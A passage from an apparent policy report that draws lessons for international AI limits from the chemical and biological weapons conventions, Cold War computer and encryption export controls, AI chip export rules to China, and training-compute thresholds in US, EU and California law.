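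A government can always claim good intentions, so the definition also mentions types and quantities. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), calls this part a safeguard against abuse of the test of intent. A few grams of nerve agent might be for testing gas masks, but a hundred tonnes could not be. Shells and bombs "specifically designed" to release poison also count as chemical weapons, even when they are empty.

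The limits of the permitted purposes are unclear. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic aerosol, which killed more than a hundred hostages. It was unclear from the treaty's text whether this counted as lawful law enforcement. Members did not vote until 2021, over Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs on people is not a legitimate police use.

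### How inspectors check a purpose

Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the chemical convention adds lists and quantities to its general ban. The OPCW background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria for the convention's three lists, called schedules. The quantities below come from the convention's verification annex.

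| Group | What belongs in it | When a government must declare a plant | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Above 100 grams a year for research or medicine; a country may hold no more than 1 tonne in all | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals usable for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale trade | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times those amounts |
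| Schedule 3 | Chemicals usable for making weapons that industry produces in bulk | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of plants that might be able to make weapons | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | Above 200 tonnes a year |

A chemical that isn't on any schedule is still illegal as a weapon. The schedules determine only what governments must report, what they may trade and where inspectors routinely go.

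In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared plant, checks whether its records and equipment match the declaration, and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 of these industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic, and 130 of each year's inspections were to be at plants in the last row of the table. There are several thousand such plants, so on average each can expect an inspection every few decades.

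The thresholds are meant to catch an army stockpiling for war. An army needs tonnes of poison, which is hard to make without a plant that somebody has to declare or hide. A small group needs far less. The Aum Shinrikyo sect killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin it had made itself, and an assassin can kill with an amount below every threshold in the table. For these cases the convention depends on national police and customs officers.

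### Challenge inspections and managed access

A state that meant to cheat would leave the plant out of its declaration. The convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours.

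An innocent state may still have secrets at the site, so the annex on verification sets out a procedure called managed access to protect them. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may insist that inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that they don't learn a company's recipe. It can also restrict inspectors to some of the buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is lawful. The OPCW also has strict rules on what its staff may do with the information they collect. Its deputy director-general told the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that such rules are essential because inspections are intrusive.

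The challenge inspection is an ingenious arrangement, but inspectors have used it only in exercises. In July 2025, the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no state had requested one since 1997, and the background paper repeated this in October.

Governments have fairly obvious reasons not to request an inspection. A request may reveal their intelligence, the accused state could retaliate by requesting one in return, and a team that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. They have preferred gentler steps. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain sent Russia a formal request for clarification, and Russia answered eight days later. According to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May. The OPCW has also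 sent improvised missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine, several at the invitation of the country concerned.

Preparations for a real challenge inspection have fallen behind. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had still not told the OPCW which airport or border post an inspection team should use, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. The convention obliges members to settle these details in advance so that a hostile government cannot use them to delay a team.

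### Destroyed stockpiles and a false declaration

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members declared, which inspectors have confirmed. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Fourteen states also declared 97 factories for making or filling chemical weapons, and they have demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The only states outside the convention are Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it.

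Syria is the convention's worst failure. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention the next month. It declared weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), and an international mission removed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016, the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared was gone.

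The declaration was false. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's schedules and which Syria could buy legally. The OPCW (2026) has attributed attacks to the Syrian armed forces in four investigation reports and to Islamic State in a fifth. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but stronger measures would have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Assad.

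Inspectors had said for years that they could not verify Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, but they found the missing weapons only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited them in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites Syria had never listed, including rockets of the type fired at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). By August they had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The work also depends on donors, and Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) warns that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

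Routine inspection worked on what Syria declared but was nearly useless for finding what it hid. It did give other governments an official, technical reason for distrust. The attacks still counted as violations even when the poison was ordinary chlorine, which a treaty consisting only of a list would not have covered.

The lists themselves have changed slowly. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter nearly died in the English city of Salisbury from a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The general purpose criterion already made the poisoning illegal, but no Novichok was on a schedule, so no government had to declare one, even though a Soviet chemist had revealed their existence in 1992. In November 2019 members added them to Schedule 1, along with another group of nerve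 agents, in the first amendment to the schedules in the convention's history. The change took effect the following June. Part of the reason for the delay was that listing a chemical means describing it publicly, and governments did not want to draw attention to these.

### A ban with nobody to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention has much the same prohibition as the chemical convention but almost no institutions to implement it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. The OPCW has inspectors, a governing council that reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region, and programmes that help members with peaceful chemistry. The biological convention has a support unit of three people, a conference every five years and, since 1987, an annual form in which members are supposed to describe their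 laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, cheated almost from the start. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat eventually employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for weapons, including some meant for intercontinental missiles. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other members had no way to check. Western governments learnt the scale of the programme from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

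Wasil and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of inspections. They are probably right, but inspections might not have been enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much wider powers in Iraq than any treaty gives, and Iraq still concealed its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. Biology is hard to inspect because organisms multiply. A government can destroy its whole stock before the inspectors arrive and grow it again from a freezer vial, using the same fermenters that make vaccines. Biological inspectors therefore have no set quantity to look for, as nuclear inspectors do with 8 kg of plutonium.

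Members did try to add inspections. A group of experts began studying methods in 1992, and in 1995 a separate group began negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, which ended the talks. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also objected that visits would expose the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies and information about its defences against germs.

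The complaints that inspections would reveal too little and that they would reveal too much are compatible, although supporters of the protocol found them contradictory. If honest and dishonest laboratories look alike, an inspector can learn a great deal about the honest ones and still fail to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this combination for technologies with many users and no visible difference between civilian and military work. The companies' positions also mattered. American chemical manufacturers had helped to design the inspections of their own industry, while the drug companies opposed the protocol.

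Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that verification is essential. They list the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections among the reasons for its effectiveness, but nobody has used that power, so it probably helped only if the threat deterred someone. Their broader conclusion also needs some qualification, because Syria cheated under inspection and few countries are known to have sought biological weapons even though the biological convention has no inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from an independent observer who reports on the Geneva talks, credits the convention with a major part in keeping such weapons rare. Many armies also thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be worth having, and it is difficult to separate the convention's effect from theirs.

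### The attempt to repair it

Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. In December 2022 members created a working group to strengthen the convention, with seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group, which decides by consensus, spent its first five sessions on general discussion. Its Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, circulated a first paper of possible elements in May 2025, and a draft text followed for the August session (CBW Events). The eighth session, in February 2026, made only modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

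The ninth session, in August 2026, went better after a bad start. Delegates had accepted many passages in informal meetings, but on the first day several declined to accept the same words in public. The chair suggested that they all go home and decide whether they wanted to be serious. Delegates also had to settle whether "biannually" in a 2011 commitment meant twice a year or every other year. By the end of the week, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

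That percentage overstates how close members are to agreement, because no part of the text binds any of them until all accept the whole. Iran and Russia have objected most often in recent sessions, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as deeply contested: some states want easier access to materials and know-how for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

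Even if adopted, the draft would be a modest step. It would create one body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation, and outline what future discussions of verification might cover, but it would not create an inspectorate. The chair told delegates in August that AI had begun to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The general purpose criterion already covers such viruses as weapons, just as it covered Novichoks, but nobody has the job of looking for them.

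### What a ban on purposes could do for AI

A rule about purposes suits a technology with many uses. It would not restrict people who use a model for ordinary work, and it would apply to new models without amendment. Several of the proposed red lines for AI discussed in a later section take this form.

Evidence of purpose would be much harder to find for AI than for chemical weapons. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent has no peaceful explanation, but a very large AI model has many, and its weights contain nothing comparable to a shell designed to burst and spread poison. The purpose becomes visible when someone uses the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask it to do, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025, although some of the intrusions had succeeded by then. No company can monitor how people use an open-weight model on their own machines.

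Some AI systems do have an obvious purpose. Software that selects targets for a weapon is closer to a purpose-built munition, and an agreement could ban certain kinds of it outright, as the chemical convention bans empty gas shells. But an army can delete a program before an inspection and restore it afterwards, much as a germ laboratory can regrow its stock. AI is more like biology than chemistry in this respect, which is discouraging because the biological convention has fared worse than the chemical one.

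A ban on purposes would also not cover accidents. A laboratory that lets a germ escape during legitimate vaccine research has not broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and a developer who accidentally lost control of an advanced AI system would not have broken a similar ban on harmful purposes. Many people who want international limits on AI fear this loss of control most.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the chemical convention as one of the models for their plan to track chips, but they don't want to rely only on rules about end use. In practice the convention doesn't either, since OPCW inspectors also spend their time on plants and tonnages. Its general purpose criterion defines what is illegal, and inspectors use its schedules to decide where to look. An AI agreement could copy that division, with a general ban on certain purposes and a measurable threshold that determines which developers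 must declare their work. The threshold would need revising far more often than the chemical schedules, which went unchanged for 22 years.

Managed access may be the most useful practice to borrow from chemical inspections. An instrument that reports only whether a listed substance is present lets an inspector check a factory without learning its recipes. Wasil and colleagues mention a similar idea for data centres, in which the hardware would alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code or networking patterns. The chemical instrument works because each listed substance has a known signature. A device could perhaps measure and report the size of a training run without exposing the model, but no one has yet identified a signature for what the developer intends to do with the model.

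## Computers, encryption and AI chips: performance limits that had to keep moving

States have already agreed on numerical limits for one general-purpose technology, the computer. For decades the United States and its allies restricted exports to their rivals of computers that exceeded an agreed performance limit. These controls are the closest precedent for a numerical limit on AI. The large difference is that they applied only to what members sold to others, so no member had to give up any computing power of its own.

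### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for the US Congress. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its technology was found to be far behind the West's. McLoughlin and Fergusson take this as a sign that CoCom had worked, though central planning was probably also a cause. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on whom to restrict.

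The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Russia, once CoCom's main target, is a member, but China is not. Members agree by consensus on a list of goods to control and their performance limits, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members report refusals to one another within 60 days, but a member may still sell what another has refused.

### How fast is too fast?

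By the early 1990s, the limits for computers used a measure called "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of the most operations a machine could do each second, given in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula multiplied each processor's rate by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit processor's rate therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit processor's rate counted for two thirds. The formula then combined the results for all the machine's processors.

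The performance limit was meant to hinder military design work, above all the simulation of nuclear explosions. But computer speed was always only loosely connected to that work. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, was designed on a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS. They also point out that a fast computer is little use for simulating a nuclear test without data from real tests, which few countries have.

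From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed an individual licence to sell computers above a certain speed to the third tier, which contained about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives that speed limit from 1996 and the general American limit for earlier years.

| Year of change | American limit, in MTOPS |
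|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian customers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian customers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian customers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all customers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that the limit had been raised seven times in eight years, nearly a thousandfold in total. The limit doubled about every ten months on average, faster than processors were improving, because ordinary computers also came to contain more processors. By 2004 a new desktop computer performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 civilian limit had still applied, it would have caught many home computers.

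Officials justified the increases mainly by pointing to the computers already on sale. The rule published in the Federal Register (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers of that speed were so widely available. A 1997 law also required the President to tell Congress what military uses the faster machines had and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found that the President's reports did not do this properly.

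The last increase was not even a good description of the market. The White House said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came to about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had relied largely on information from the industry that wanted the change. The United States also acted before the other Wassenaar members had agreed, and State Department officials worried that this would make consensus harder to reach on other goods. The others did accept 190,000 that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.)

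### Clusters, inspections and a new formula

Buyers could get around a limit on single machines by linking many cheap computers, each within the limit, and running them as one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built such clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the limit was 28,000. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries.

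The evidence was more mixed than GAO's title suggests. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build because, without a vendor's software, someone had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, but the State Department thought clusters had made control impossible. The State Department has proved mostly right, since developers now train every large AI model on a cluster.

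Checking was weak as well. Congress required American officials to visit the faster computers after delivery, but China allowed no such visits until 1998. In January 2002 the official responsible said about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for machines that had become too slow to need control. Officials did sometimes find a machine in the wrong place. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, and it went back to the United States. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

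Several expert reviews recommended dropping MTOPS, and one of them, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that no other single measure would do better. Governments changed the formula instead. In December 2005, Wassenaar members adopted "adjusted peak performance", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put into American rules the following April. This measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second. The rate is then multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others, so an ordinary server scores a third as much as a vector machine of the same speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the President's reason for the change was that the new formula better separated special-order machines from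 those anybody could buy, which made market availability, the reason for raising the old limit, part of the formula itself.

The new limit, which replaced the one of 190,000 MTOPS, started at 0.75 and also had to be raised. Visual Compliance, a service for exporters, reported that members agreed in December 2009 to raise it. After several more increases, it reached 70.

### Encryption: a good measure that still failed

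Encryption software went through the same cycle in less time. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and someone without the key can always try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Governments feared that their intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read foreign messages. Key length was an unusually good proxy for this risk because it is part of a product's specification and shows how much work it takes to try every key.

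In the early 1990s the United States generally let companies export mass-market encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations for eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser. The government then allowed 56 bits for companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

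Five months later, Wassenaar members agreed on 56 bits as the general limit, with 64 bits for mass-market products. Public-key ciphers, which need much longer keys for the same security, had a limit of 512 bits. A low limit made some sense because the purpose was to keep exported encryption breakable, but it meant that members had agreed to sell foreign customers encryption that a charity could break.

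In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of encryption with keys of any length to most non-government customers, after a technical review, and that December the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that offered it. Strong encryption was also already available abroad. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, had printed its source code as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

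The old limits weakened security long after governments relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the 512-bit export keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

Published model weights are as hard to withdraw as the encryption program PGP was, which is one reason governments that want to restrict AI have concentrated on chips.

### Total processing performance

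Adjusted peak performance was the wrong measure for AI chips. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so these chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the measure ignores. In October 2022 the United States introduced a different one for exports to China, without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. BIS now calls it total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved.

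If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the length prevents a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different length.

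The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It included the second condition because training needs many chips working together. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections in the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. They did as many 16-bit operations a second as the originals but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover them.

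A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule to restrict China's access further, and removed the condition about connections. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to prevent buyers from combining many small chips, the same problem that clusters had posed earlier. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 was also controlled if its density was at least 1.6, as was one with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density was at least 3.2.

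Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of about 2,370. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. Both figures are just below the limits.

| Chip | TPP | How it stood under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Above the 2022 limits |
| A800 | about 5,000 | Slower connections; legal until the 2023 rule |
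| H100 | about 15,800 | Above the 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Slower connections; legal until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | Below the 2023 limits; restricted separately in April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Presumed refusal until January 2026, then case-by-case review |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. The H20 was weaker than its predecessors for training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. That use became more important as models spent longer calculating each answer. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

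Nvidia did all this without breaking the rules as written. When a performance limit is published, manufacturers know exactly how good a product they may sell, and those with a large market in the restricted countries will design products to fit the limit. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but companies could not plan by it and officials could apply it unevenly.

### The rules in late 2026

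In January 2026 the government set the limit to fit particular chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. BIS still requires a licence for each sale but now judges applications for such chips case by case.

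The conditions cover more than speed. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the specifications. The laboratory can establish what a chip can do, but it is harder to verify who uses it, and for that BIS depends on the buyer's paperwork.

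US approval of AI chip sales to China has not clearly led to shipments. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records, released by a congressional committee, are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. On 18 November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had stopped the sales.

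The day after that report, a new rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect. Export rules had covered the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre as long as they stayed there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

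"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is fairly typical, these chips would need nearly eight months for a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the example in the first section. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and the training of modest models, but not the largest runs.

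The rule also adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as a single system. This deals with the objection that GAO raised in 2000, but the total is harder to establish than a chip's speed, which is on its data sheet, because it depends on knowing who owns each customer and how much computing power each one uses. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

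Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers chips sent to these countries more likely to be diverted to places such as China. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule would have put most of the world under a system of tiers and controlled some model weights. In an unusual line, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the new rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

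### Smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have provided around a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year, but estimates of that share range from 1 to 40 per cent. An April 2026 estimate by Epoch AI was somewhat higher, though the two ranges overlap.

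Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The difference of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, such as how each classifies goods in transit. Investigators have also looked at Megaspeed, which reportedly bought $12 billion of AI chips from Nvidia, some of which may have gone on to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

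These figures suggest that smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. They also show why proposals to verify a treaty by tracking chips call for a registry that records each chip from the factory onwards. Under export licensing, regulators often lose track of a chip after it reaches its first buyer.

### The gap in computing power and in models

The United States has far more computing power than China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, according to Epoch AI, whose estimate excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted smuggled chips, rented computing power and more domestic production, and put China's share at about an eighth of the world's total. China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's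 leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Separate controls on chipmaking machines and high-speed memory are part of the reason.

The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes instead that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). In March 2026, it put the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent. The disagreement is partly about units, since a small difference in score can still take months to make up. But the two sources also disagree about whether a Chinese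 model has ever led, and Epoch AI's broad index is probably the better guide to that. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies led before October 2022, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for strict controls, points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly of a shortage of computing power. Their complaints are better evidence of the controls' effect than the gap itself, because these companies know what they would have bought. The complaints show that the controls hold back Chinese developers, but not by how many months.

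China has perhaps an eighth of the world's computing power but has stayed within about a year of the AI frontier. Chip controls have so far delayed Chinese models by months at most, if Epoch AI's figures are right, and have not kept any known capability from Chinese developers.

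## Training compute as the line drawn in AI law

Chip controls limit the hardware a buyer can own. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and California have also set legal thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose training run exceeds the threshold has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. None of these laws forbids training above the threshold, though a draft treaty discussed in the next section would.

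Lawmakers needed a test they could apply before anyone knew what a new model could do. A developer has to book chips and electricity months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. Compute had also tracked ability well for years. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's average error fell by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, had the largest training run then known, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates.

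### Estimating the size of a run

The rule of thumb for pretraining, six operations per weight for each piece of text, comes from counting the arithmetic. To predict what comes next, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards from the error, calculating how much each intermediate result contributed to it and how much each weight should change. Each of those calculations takes about two more operations per weight. So

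compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights (engineers also call them parameters, in a different sense from the parameters of an agreement) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of July 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

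The hardware gives a second estimate. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 35 to 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they did between 3.8 and 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to the first estimate. But an outsider rarely knows how many hours a developer used or how busy the chips were. Wrongly guessing whether the chips used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers also changes the estimate by a factor of two.

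An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so 100,000 of them would need about a month. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $140 million, and 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million.

### The lines and the duties they trigger

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" as broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked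 the order in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later. The rule therefore ended before any known release had reached that threshold, although developers also had to report planned training runs.

The European Union set its line ten times lower and gave it a different legal effect. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes they do once cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and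 protect the models from theft.

California's first attempt, the Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, used both compute and cost to decide which models it covered, and would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as pretraining. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own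 cybersecurity incidents*. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if a life is at risk.

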